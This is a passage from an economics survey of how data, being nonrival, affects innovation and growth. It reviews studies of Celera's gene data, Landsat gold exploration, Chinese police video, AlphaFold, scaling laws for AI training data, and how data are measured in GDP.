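In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010, final version 2013), Williams measured how these terms affected later research. Among genes first sequenced in 2001, those held by Celera had an average of 1.2 scientific papers linking them to a disease or other trait by 2009, compared with 2.1 for the rest. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3.0 percent of Celera's genes and 5.4 percent of the others.

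Part of this gap comes from differences between the genes rather than from access. The public project had given priority to genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising to begin with. When Williams controlled for how much scientists had written about each gene up to 2000, the gap shrank to 0.33 papers (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.52) and 1.4 percentage points for tests (0.4 to 2.4). Relative to the average gene, these are losses of 15 and 23 percent. Her estimates with such controls range from 12 to 35 percent across four measures of research and products, and she summarizes them as 20 to 30 percent.

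She also followed the same genes over time. While Celera's terms applied, a gene attracted 0.11 fewer papers a year (0.09 to 0.13), a large drop from an average of 0.24. Research picked up in the first year of free access. But interest in newly sequenced genes might have grown during those years anyway, so a comparison among Celera's own genes is more convincing. The public project released 1,047 of these genes in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and the number of earlier papers on a gene does not predict the year of its release.

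The genes released in 2003 soon attracted as many new papers a year as the others, but through 2009 scientists had linked fewer of them to traits. The difference is significant at the 5 percent level only in 2007 and 2008. Williams could not reject that an additional year of restrictions permanently set research on a gene back by one year. That would be a level effect, since knowledge about these genes would grow at the normal rate but a year late.

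Celera's data reached fewer users than free data would have, although by the Coase theorem the restrictions should not have mattered. If Pfizer had an idea for a test based on one of Celera's genes, both companies stood to gain from a licence. But to negotiate one before developing the test, Pfizer would have had to reveal its idea to a company that developed gene-based products itself. If Pfizer developed the test first, Celera could have demanded much of the profit. Academics had doubts too, and one scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her graduate students. Celera wanted to sell its data, unlike the firms in Jones and Tonetti's model, which hold data back because they fear competitors.

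Patents on genes seem to have done less harm. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) linked the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so simply comparing them with unpatented genes would be misleading. Two methods that account for this difference both suggest that gene patents had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on later innovation.

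The difference probably arises because a patent makes the sequence public, as with Romer's widget, whereas Celera's contracts limited access to the data themselves. If so, reuse depends more on whether others can get the data than on whether somebody owns rights in them.

### Satellite images and gold

In 1972 NASA launched the first Landsat satellite, which photographed the Earth's surface in squares 185 kilometres across. A US government data centre sold the images to anyone at moderate prices. Geologists can use such images to spot faults and rock types that often accompany gold.

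Technical failures and clouds left some regions without usable satellite images for years. An early draft, *The Private Impact of Public Maps* (Nagaraj 2015), argued that these gaps had little to do with where the gold was. This made it possible to compare regions that already had images with regions that did not yet have them. The published version, *The Private Impact of Public Data* (Nagaraj 2022), found that the rate of significant gold discoveries nearly doubled after a region was mapped. The share of discoveries made by new entrants, mostly small exploration companies, rose from about 10 to 25 percent.

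Together, these two figures imply that established companies also gained. If total discoveries rose from 100 to 200, entrants' discoveries rose from 10 to 50 and established companies' from 90 to 150. Neither group's use of the images kept the other from using them, which is horizontal nonrivalry among direct competitors.

The count of discoveries is most uncertain for smaller deposits. Nagaraj used a commercial database whose compilers believe it includes 99 percent of giant gold and base-metal deposits and 93 percent of major ones, but only 65 percent of moderate ones.

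A small example shows why entrants benefit more. Suppose a deposit is worth 100 and each site has a 10 percent chance of containing one, so exploring a site brings in 10 on average. Each firm has its own site, and 20 of 100 established companies and 5 of 100 entrants have low costs. Low-cost firms can explore for 5, while the others would have to spend 20. Only the low-cost firms explore, so the expected number of discoveries is 2 for established companies and 0.5 for entrants. Now suppose images show that one site in ten has a 28 percent chance and the others 8 percent. Low-cost firms still explore every site they have, and high-cost firms now explore the promising ones, which bring in 28 on average. Expected discoveries rise to 4.2 for established companies and 3.2 for entrants.

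Better data can also reduce the number of discoveries. Suppose three quarters of firms have low costs, and the images show that a quarter of sites have a 28 percent chance and the rest only 4 percent. Firms then abandon the poor sites. With 100 firms, expected discoveries fall from 7.5 to 7, but spending on exploration falls from 375 to about 219, so firms are better off. A count of discoveries would not measure this gain. As in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, the gain is limited because the most firms can do is avoid every empty site.

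Gold exploration can also lead firms to duplicate each other's work, which the growth models leave out. Many firms can use the same image, but only one can own the deposit. If several firms have low costs and can explore the same promising site, up to five will find it worthwhile, since a fifth of 28 still exceeds 5. If five do, four waste their money, because one would have been enough to find the gold. In Jones and Tonetti's model, each firm uses shared data to improve its own product, so this duplication cannot occur.

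Scientists have used the images too. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, studied how scientific research changed when Landsat data became easier to obtain. They found a large increase in the quantity and quality of research, and scientists with fewer resources benefited disproportionately. Prospectors and scientists used the same archive, so the two studies together suggest that one body of data can serve both industry and research. Neither study measures whether the two uses together produced more than the sum of what each would have produced separately.

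### Police video and commercial software

A study of Chinese facial-recognition companies comes closest to testing vertical nonrivalry. These companies supply police departments with software that identifies people in street-camera video, and the work gives them access to large amounts of video they could not get elsewhere. One contract in Heilongjiang Province, for example, called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A company can use the same video, or an algorithm trained on it, to make software that tracks shoppers in a store.

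In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) describe this with two production functions, one for government software and one for commercial software. The same quantity of government data enters both, as the same d enters production and research in Cong and colleagues' model. But engineers have to work on one or the other. A police contract could therefore either help a company's commercial business or draw engineers away from it.

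Beraja and colleagues matched 7,837 companies with their government contracts and with the software they had registered with the Chinese authorities. Every company in the main comparison had won a police contract. The companies differed in the number of modern surveillance cameras per person in the area when they won their first police contract. The researchers call that contract data-rich if the number was above the median and data-scarce if it was below.

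Over the next three years, a company with a data-rich contract released 1.9 more commercial products than one with a data-scarce contract (95 percent confidence interval 0.8 to 2.9), an increase of about 20 percent over what it had produced before the contract. It also released 2.9 more government products (1.7 to 4.2). The advantage in commercial software was about 1.0 after one year, 0.5 after eighteen months and 1.9 after three years, so the result depends a good deal on the last year.

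The study compares contracts that gave companies more data with contracts that gave them less. Companies with data-scarce contracts also increased their commercial output, by 5.8 products over three years relative to the general trend. About three quarters of the increase after a data-rich contract would therefore have followed a data-scarce one too. That part could be due to money, reputation or the smaller amount of data, and the study does not separate these causes.

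Beraja and colleagues had to rule out other advantages of data-rich contracts before attributing the remaining quarter to data. The companies that won these contracts were older, had more capital and had produced more software. But their output had not been growing noticeably faster than the other companies' before the contract. The table lists the other checks.

| Other possible explanation | Check |
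|---|---|
| Stronger companies win data-rich contracts | Compare each company with its own past, and allow for age, capital, outside funding and earlier software |
| The contract brings more money, richer local customers or different work | Allow for the contract's value, local GDP per person and the wording of the contract |
| The contract improves the company's reputation | Look only at subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract |
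| The company has political connections | Leave out Beijing and Shanghai, or leave out contracts in the company's home province |

The advantage in commercial software remained in every case. The check on reputation is especially well designed because customers already know the parent company, while the new subsidiary's contract still brings new data.

Mistakes in sorting the software could also have distorted the results. Beraja and colleagues trained a program to decide whether each product was for government or commercial customers, and its labels matched those of human judges only 72 percent of the time. If it labelled some police software as commercial, the increase in police software would make the commercial increase look too large. They repeated the analysis using only products the program classified with more confidence, and the results hardly changed.

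The evidence that the data are nonrival is that the police still have full use of the video after a company has trained a commercial product on it. An increase in both kinds of software does not prove this by itself, because a company that hired more engineers would also produce more of both. The study does show that the second use was valuable, and that the demands of police work on engineers did not cancel out that value.

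It is less clear whether the companies reused the video or the algorithms they had trained on it. Beraja and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. David Yang, one of the three economists, told Harvard Magazine (*Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage*, 2022) that their "speculation" was that companies apply the same algorithm in several places. In Jones and Tonetti's terms, the algorithm is an idea, so reusing it would be an example of the familiar nonrivalry of ideas. Companies may also have learned to handle large data sets. They released more software for storing and managing data after data-rich contracts, but controlling for their earlier experience with such software barely changed the main result.

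The two uses also do not correspond exactly to production and research in the growth models, because both involve developing software, one kind for the police and the other for shops. The study shows that data can serve two purposes within one company, but it does not measure data's contribution to research itself.

Unlike the Landsat images, the police video was available only to companies with contracts. Beraja and colleagues note that this could discourage others from entering the market. An earlier version of the study, *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (2021), included a growth model in which a surveillance state's demand for AI may raise growth as a side effect, but also distorts innovation, draws resources away from other work and infringes on civil liberties. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman conclude that governments may be justified in providing data when its uses overlap strongly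 and citizens have limited concerns about privacy.

### Fifty years of protein structures

The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, opened in 1971 with seven structures. Biologists determined each structure by experiment, often by firing X-rays at crystals, and deposited the result for others to use. By 2020 the archive held about 170,000 structures. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used them to train AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

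Biologists who deposited protein structures in the 1970s did not have a program like AlphaFold in mind, and their own use of the structures did not reduce what DeepMind could do with them decades later. The raw data themselves, and not only the knowledge made from them, were nonrival over time.

The archive kept its value because proteins hardly change. The shape of a given protein does not drift on a human timescale, so in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model b is 1 and v is 0, and the law of motion for the stock of knowledge becomes

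Ω(next period) = Ω + m/e

Every old record counts as much as a new one of the same quality.

The archive's curators estimate that determining a structure costs about $100,000 on average. At that price, replacing 170,000 structures would cost about $17 billion, which DeepMind didn't have to spend because the archive was open. This is a replacement cost, and the data's value in any one use could be higher or lower.

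The AlphaFold 2 case is weaker evidence than the others because it has no comparison group. Nobody knows what DeepMind would have achieved with a smaller archive, or how much it would have paid for access. AlphaFold 2 also depended on large databases of protein sequences, new methods and a lot of computing power. The case shows that an important second use can appear decades after the first, but not how often this happens.

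### From firms and fields to national growth

All the comparisons are between genes, regions or companies, and such differences can overstate the gain to a whole economy. Suppose two regions would each have had 90 gold discoveries without satellite images. If images of one region only draw explorers away from the other, the mapped region might have 120 discoveries and the other 60. The mapped region would then have twice as many, but the total would still be 180.

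Williams raises the same problem with genes. Scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on others, in which case the loss was the difference in value between the projects they chose and the ones they would have preferred, rather than the full value of the missing research. Similarly, a Chinese company that sells more software to shops may be taking customers from a competitor. It seems unlikely that all the gains are of this kind, since data that make exploration or programming more productive should also raise total output, but none of these studies measures that total.

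The estimates also cover too little time to separate level effects from growth effects. Three years of additional software would look much the same whether φ were 0 or 1. The study of Celera's genes comes closest to separating them because it follows research for up to eight years, and the permanent delay of about a year is consistent with a level effect. But the restriction was temporary and covered a small fraction of genes, so the result is also compatible with a φ of 1 for science as a whole.

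### Who collects data that everyone can use

Open access helps people who want to use existing data, but it may discourage others from collecting more. Celera is the only one of these cases in which the collector depended on selling access. The US government paid for Landsat, the Chinese police record video for their own purposes, and biologists rely mostly on grants and earn recognition by publishing. These cases therefore show what reuse can achieve once data exist, but they provide little evidence about how much private firms would collect if they had to give their data away.

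Celera's story suggests that the incentive can matter. When the company announced in 1998 that it would sequence the genome within three years, the public project moved its target from 2005 to 2003, a change many observers attributed to Celera. If Celera entered because it hoped to sell data, and the competition made all genes available sooner, the restrictions may have done more good than harm. Williams takes Celera's entry as given, so her estimates do not show whether this happened.

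By a rough calculation, competition from Celera would have offset the research lost under its terms if it had made all 27,882 genes available just one month earlier. Celera's terms applied to 1,047 genes for about one year and 635 for about two, or roughly 2,300 gene-years, which is about what a month's earlier access to every gene would have gained. This assumes that each year under Celera's terms lost a full year of research on the gene, the most pessimistic reading of Williams's last comparison, and that research on every gene is equally valuable. The public project had finished some genes before Celera existed, and if competition could speed up only half of the 27,882 genes, the break-even point would be two months.

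Restricting access was not necessarily the best way to pay for the data. Williams points out that a government or another buyer could have paid Celera a lump sum and released the data at once. This would preserve the incentive to collect data without limiting their use, but the buyer would have to value the data before anyone knew all their uses.

How much open access reduces the supply of data depends on where the data come from. A carmaker's customers generate driving logs whether or not the carmaker can sell the logs, so opening them would probably reduce supply less than opening gene sequences would. The carmaker might still install fewer sensors or store less of what they record. Data that take deliberate work to collect, such as the weather records in Xie and Zhang's model, are more like Celera's gene sequences, and open access to them usually requires someone else to pay for the work.

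## How large the returns to data are

For growth models, economists need to know the percentage by which output rises when a firm or laboratory has 1 percent more data. This percentage is η in production and ξ in research. The studies of genes, satellite images and police video do not measure it. Economists have rough estimates of η but so far have only assumed values for ξ.

### Two routes to η

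Jones and Tonetti prefer to infer η from spending. In their model, if consumers own the data, firms spend a fixed fraction of GDP on it:

data's share of GDP = (1 − 1/σ) · η/(1−η)

With σ at 4, their guess of 5 percent implies an η of 0.0625, and their upper bound of 10 percent implies 0.118. Neither percentage comes from statistics, because most firms use data that their own customers generate, so there is no payment to measure.

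Their second route uses image recognition. Researchers at Google had trained programs on 10 million to 300 million images, and Facebook had run a similar exercise. In both cases the error rate falls as a power of the number of images. Jones and Tonetti obtain five estimates of the exponent, from 0.033 to 0.143, with a mean of 0.082. At the mean, doubling the images multiplies the error rate by

2^(−0.082) = 0.945

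so errors fall by 5.5 percent. (Jones and Tonetti give 5.9 percent, which is the rise in the inverse of the error rate.) Halving the errors would take about 4,700 times as many images.

There is no good reason to expect productivity to be the inverse of the error rate. If it were, η would equal the exponent, and 0.082 would be close to the figure from spending. Suppose a driving program goes from one serious mistake every 1,000 miles to one every 2,000. A taxi company still needs a safety driver in each car, so its output per worker stays the same. Once mistakes are rare enough for the company to remove the driver, output per worker jumps. Falling error rates can therefore raise productivity very little for years and then raise it a lot.

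Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that they don't know how errors translate into productivity. They use the machine learning evidence mainly to support the shape of their production function, since the error rate in the Google study shows no sign of levelling off. They also cite Hestness and colleagues (2017), who found exponents of 0.07 to 0.35 in speech recognition, translation and image classification. The top of that range is too high for η in their model, where η must be below 1/σ, or 0.25.

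### Why there is no estimate of ξ

Cong and colleagues set ξ at 0.5 in their examples. They chose this value and did not estimate it.

Research budgets can understate the returns to data because laboratories get some data for free. In Cong and colleagues' equation, a laboratory that pays for all its inputs spends a fraction ξ of its budget on data. DeepMind got the Protein Data Bank's structures for free, so estimating ξ from its budget would give a value near zero for a project that depended on them.

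According to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025), directly estimating data's contribution to production would require each AI company's training data, model performance and revenue. None of this is public for individual firms. Estimating ξ would require the same kind of record for laboratories, with discoveries in place of revenue.

How much this gap matters depends on φ. In the 2022 model with both uses of data, ξ affects long-run growth if φ is 1, but it affects only the level of output if φ is less than 1.

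### More weeks or more products

In Bajari and colleagues' study of Amazon, forecast errors for a product fell with the square root of the number of weeks of data, so the exponent is 0.5. At that rate, the error after a year of sales is 14 percent of the error after one week, and after two years it is 10 percent. Old records are worth keeping, although most of the gain comes early.

Other old records may be worth less. Jones and Tonetti cite Chiou and Tucker (2017), who found little evidence that keeping search engine logs longer makes later searches much more accurate. A search engine collects so many queries each day that last year's may add little.

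Data on more products hardly improved Amazon's forecasts, but this is limited evidence against horizontal nonrivalry because adding products within one shop differs from sharing data between firms. If another shop shared its sales of a toaster, Amazon would have more observations of that toaster, which is closer to adding weeks of sales data than to adding products. Sharing could still raise the output of firms that face the same question, even if data on more varieties add little to long-run growth.

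Veldkamp and Chung point out that Amazon's forecasts also improved over the years for a given number of weeks and products, which suggests that its methods got better. Researchers who compared firms' forecasts over time without accounting for this would mistake gains from technology for gains from data.

### How language models improve with more text

AI developers have measured the returns to data more precisely than anyone else, because they can train the same model on different amounts of it. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and its loss measures its prediction errors. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained small models on web text and found that the loss has three parts. The first is a floor of about 0.58 bits per byte, which remains because nobody can predict every next word. The second shrinks as the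 model gets larger, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows, following a power law with an exponent of 0.188.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give a higher range of exponents for language models, 0.3 to 0.5. Halving the part of the loss due to limited text would then take 4 to 10 times as much text, compared with 40 times at Chai and Xiong's exponent. The table compares the estimates.

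| Task | Exponent | Fall in error when data double | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, lowest estimate | 0.033 | 2.3% | 1.3 billion times as much |
| Image recognition, mean | 0.082 | 5.5% | 4,700 times |
| Image recognition, highest estimate | 0.143 | 9.4% | 127 times |
| Language models, loss due to limited text | 0.188 | 12% | 40 times |
| Amazon sales forecasts, weeks of data | 0.5 | 29% | 4 times |

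With a spread this wide, a single η for the whole economy can only be a rough average.

The floor makes the language figure hard to compare with the others. Suppose a model's loss is 1.0, of which limited text accounts for 0.2. Doubling the text cuts that 0.2 by 12 percent, so the total loss falls by 2.4 percent, to 0.976. The exponent for total loss is therefore only about 0.035.

The choice between the two measures also determines whether returns to data have a ceiling. If productivity is the inverse of the total loss, it can rise to at most 1.7 times its present value in this example, so returns are bounded, as in Farboodi and Veldkamp's forecasting model. There is no limit if productivity is the inverse of the loss above the floor, provided the model grows with the data. We can't tell from the loss figures alone which measure is right, because small falls in the total may matter a great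 deal if they come from the hard parts of a text, such as the last step of a calculation.

Growth also depends on how fast data accumulates. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the amount of text on the web grows roughly linearly, while the computing power used for training grows exponentially. An archive that adds the same amount each year grows by 10 percent in its eleventh year and by 2 percent in its fifty-first. Even if η stayed the same, web text would contribute less to growth each year. Developers therefore have a strong reason to get more out of the text they have.

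### Training on the same text again

The simplest way to get more from existing data is to train on it more than once. Chai and Xiong measured the value of a repeated token by how much new text would have lowered the loss by the same amount. On a second pass, a token is worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one, but its value falls with further passes. With 20 or fewer training tokens per parameter (the adjustable numbers in a model), repeated tokens are worth half as much as new ones, on average, after four or five passes. With 300 tokens per parameter, this takes ten to twelve passes.

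If repeated tokens count half as much as new ones on average, a developer who makes five passes over 1 billion tokens has 4 billion repeated tokens that count as 2 billion new ones. The result is as good as training on 3 billion tokens of new text.

*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reports a compatible result, finding that larger data sets can usefully be repeated more times. Its models were trained for 100 passes on 0.2 billion to 2 billion tokens. A likely reason is that a model can memorise a small data set, after which another pass teaches it little that applies to other text.

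Too many passes do actual harm. Of the 80 repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text, 21 ended with a higher loss than the single pass. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, describe this harm with a penalty that, in its simplest form, is proportional to

(number of extra passes) · (parameters) / (distinct tokens)

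The best number of training passes over the same text is lower for larger models. In Chai and Xiong's experiments with 1 billion distinct tokens, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

The penalty depends on both the data and the training method. Lovelace and colleagues cut it by about 70 percent by using much stronger weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay in their main experiments, so better methods might raise the limits they found. Both teams worked with models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The pattern may also differ in later stages of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when developers fine-tune a model on long worked-out reasoning, repeating examples can be better than adding new ones.

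Diminishing returns to repetition don't make text rival. After ten passes, a model has nothing left to learn from the text, but another developer can still learn as much from it as the first one did. The growth models are consistent with this because D counts distinct records, not how often a firm goes through them.

### Synthetic text

Developers can also have a model write new training text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* by training over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. They tried two kinds of synthetic text. For the first, a model rephrased existing web pages, either in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. For the second, it wrote textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages.

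Rephrased text alone was no better than ordinary web text. But when the data budget was large, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text needed only a fifth to a tenth as much training to reach the same loss as models trained on web text alone. Textbook chapters alone gave clearly worse results than web text, and mixtures containing them helped only in some cases. A model with 8 billion parameters wrote better training text than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion did no better than the 8-billion one.

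Rephrasing existing pages is partly reuse, since the facts come from those pages. It also adds what the rewriting model learned from its training data, so the gain does not come from the original pages alone.

Even a large gain of this kind is a level effect, meaning a one-time rise in output. If every firm could get as much value from its data as it would from ten times the amount, an η of 0.06 would mean about 15 percent more output. To raise the growth rate permanently, developers would have to keep finding improvements of the same size.

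### Context, contamination and contracts

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that the value of a data set depends on who has it and what other data they have. For example, at the mean exponent for image recognition, a million new medical scans would cut errors by 5.5 percent for a company that already had a million similar scans, but by only 0.08 percent for one that had 100 million. If the second company had no scans of children and the new ones were all of children, the gain could be far larger, which a production function that counts only the quantity of data would not capture.

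They also argue that contamination makes data rival in practice, and give four examples: data sets that age, deliberate poisoning with false material, test questions that leak into training data, and AI graders that favour models trained on the graders' own output. Ageing and poisoning are not rivalry, because neither results from people using the data.

Leaked test questions come closer to being a rival good, because their use by some developers leaves less value for others. Suppose a university publishes 1,000 mathematics problems for testing AI models. If developers discuss the answers online and the discussion ends up in everyone's training text, a high score no longer shows that a model can do mathematics. The problems are still good practice material, so the loss affects testing much more than training.

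A contract can restrict access to data that many developers could otherwise use. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, worth more than $250 million over five years, as exclusive. News Corp's newspaper archive could train any number of models, and only the contract keeps other developers from licensing it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that exclusive access costs more, but that most licences are non-exclusive. The image library Shutterstock, for example, licensed its collection to Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple for $25 million to $30 million each.

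These fees are small compared with the 5 percent of GDP that Jones and Tonetti assume. The listed licences of News Corp, Reddit, Dotdash Meredith and the New York Times together bring in roughly $150 million a year, about 0.0005 percent of US GDP. If data account for several percent of GDP, nearly all of that value must come from data that firms collect themselves.

### Data in the national accounts

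National statisticians have begun to measure such data. The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for calculating GDP, treats data as an asset that firms produce. When a firm spends money to produce data that it will use for more than a year, the spending counts as investment and adds to GDP. A 2024 United Nations paper lists the treatment of data as one of the few changes in the new edition that may have a significant effect on GDP.

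Firms seldom sell the data they produce, so statisticians value it at its production cost, including the wages of the people who plan the collection and prepare the records. A Eurostat-IMF task team has written a handbook on how to do this, and Statistics Canada has worked on such estimates since 2019.

Cost is a poor guide to the value of a nonrival input. Suppose a carmaker spends $1 million on recording and cleaning its driving logs. If ten other firms also use the logs and each gains as much as the carmaker, the total benefit is eleven times as large, but the logs still enter the accounts at about $1 million. Cost also misses much of the value of data that are a by-product of ordinary sales. As Veldkamp and Chung note, these data cost little or nothing to create, so valuing them at cost gives them little or no value.

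Data used in research raise the opposite problem, because statisticians may count them twice. The accounts already treat research as investment and usually value it at cost. If a laboratory spends $2 million on a medical trial, including $800,000 on patient records, the whole $2 million counts as research investment. Adding the records again as a data asset would bring the total to $2.8 million.

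Farboodi and Veldkamp recommend measuring research data separately, since in their model only data that improve technology can sustain growth. Vertical nonrivalry makes this difficult because production and research can use the same data. Statisticians can divide the cost of shared data between the two uses, but any division is arbitrary.

Farboodi and Veldkamp cite a US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimate that businesses invested $72 billion in data for their own use in 2003. They give this as 0.25 percent of GDP, but US GDP was about $11.5 trillion that year, so the share was closer to 0.6 percent.

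### How much GDP may be missing

Farboodi and Veldkamp estimate a different quantity, the value of the data that customers barter for lower prices, which GDP leaves out. They value one year's data by calculating how much less a firm would be worth if it lost the data. The firm's forecasts would be worse for several years, and the value of the data is the sum of the profits it would lose as a result.

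Farboodi and Veldkamp measure forecast accuracy by comparing the sales predictions of US listed companies with actual sales. The errors became smaller between 2003 and 2018, even though companies' earnings became more volatile, so calmer markets are unlikely to be the cause. Better forecasting methods are a possible cause, but Farboodi and Veldkamp argue that these don't distort their estimate, because they value improvements in accuracy and not the number of records behind them.

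By their calculation, GDP should have been about 3 percent higher in 2003 and up to 6 percent higher in 2018. If the shortfall did double from 3 to 6 percent, true output grew about 0.2 percentage points a year faster than the statistics showed. The estimate depends heavily on how quickly data lose value, and it would be about half as large if they lost a constant 6.6 percent each year, as under the fifteen-year accounting rule. The official figure for 2003 matters less because its influence on the estimates almost disappears within five years.

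The calculation also excludes any gain from several firms using the same records. It sets ι, the share of sold data that a seller loses, at 1, so firms do not trade data in the long run. It covers data used for forecasting but not data used in research. Both omissions suggest that the full value of data could exceed 6 percent of GDP, but the estimate could also be too high if the model overstates the value of better forecasts.

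These figures can be used to check Jones and Tonetti's guess. Each share of GDP is entered into their spending formula, with σ at 4. The table shows how much faster output per person would then grow in the long run with data sharing than without it, if the population grows by 2 percent a year.

| Source of the figure | Share of GDP | Implied η | Added growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official estimate at cost, 2003 | 0.6% | 0.008 | 0.02 points |
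| Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2003 | 3% | 0.04 | 0.08 points |
| Jones and Tonetti's guess | 5% | 0.06 | 0.13 points |
| Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2018 | 6% | 0.07 | 0.16 points |
| Jones and Tonetti's upper bound | 10% | 0.12 | 0.27 points |

Farboodi and Veldkamp's estimates fall on either side of the 5 percent guess, which makes it more credible. But their model caps what forecasts can add, so their estimates are weaker evidence for endless growth. The official estimate is far lower because it measures what firms spend on data rather than what the data are worth to them. With population growth of 1 percent, the values in the last column would be half as large.
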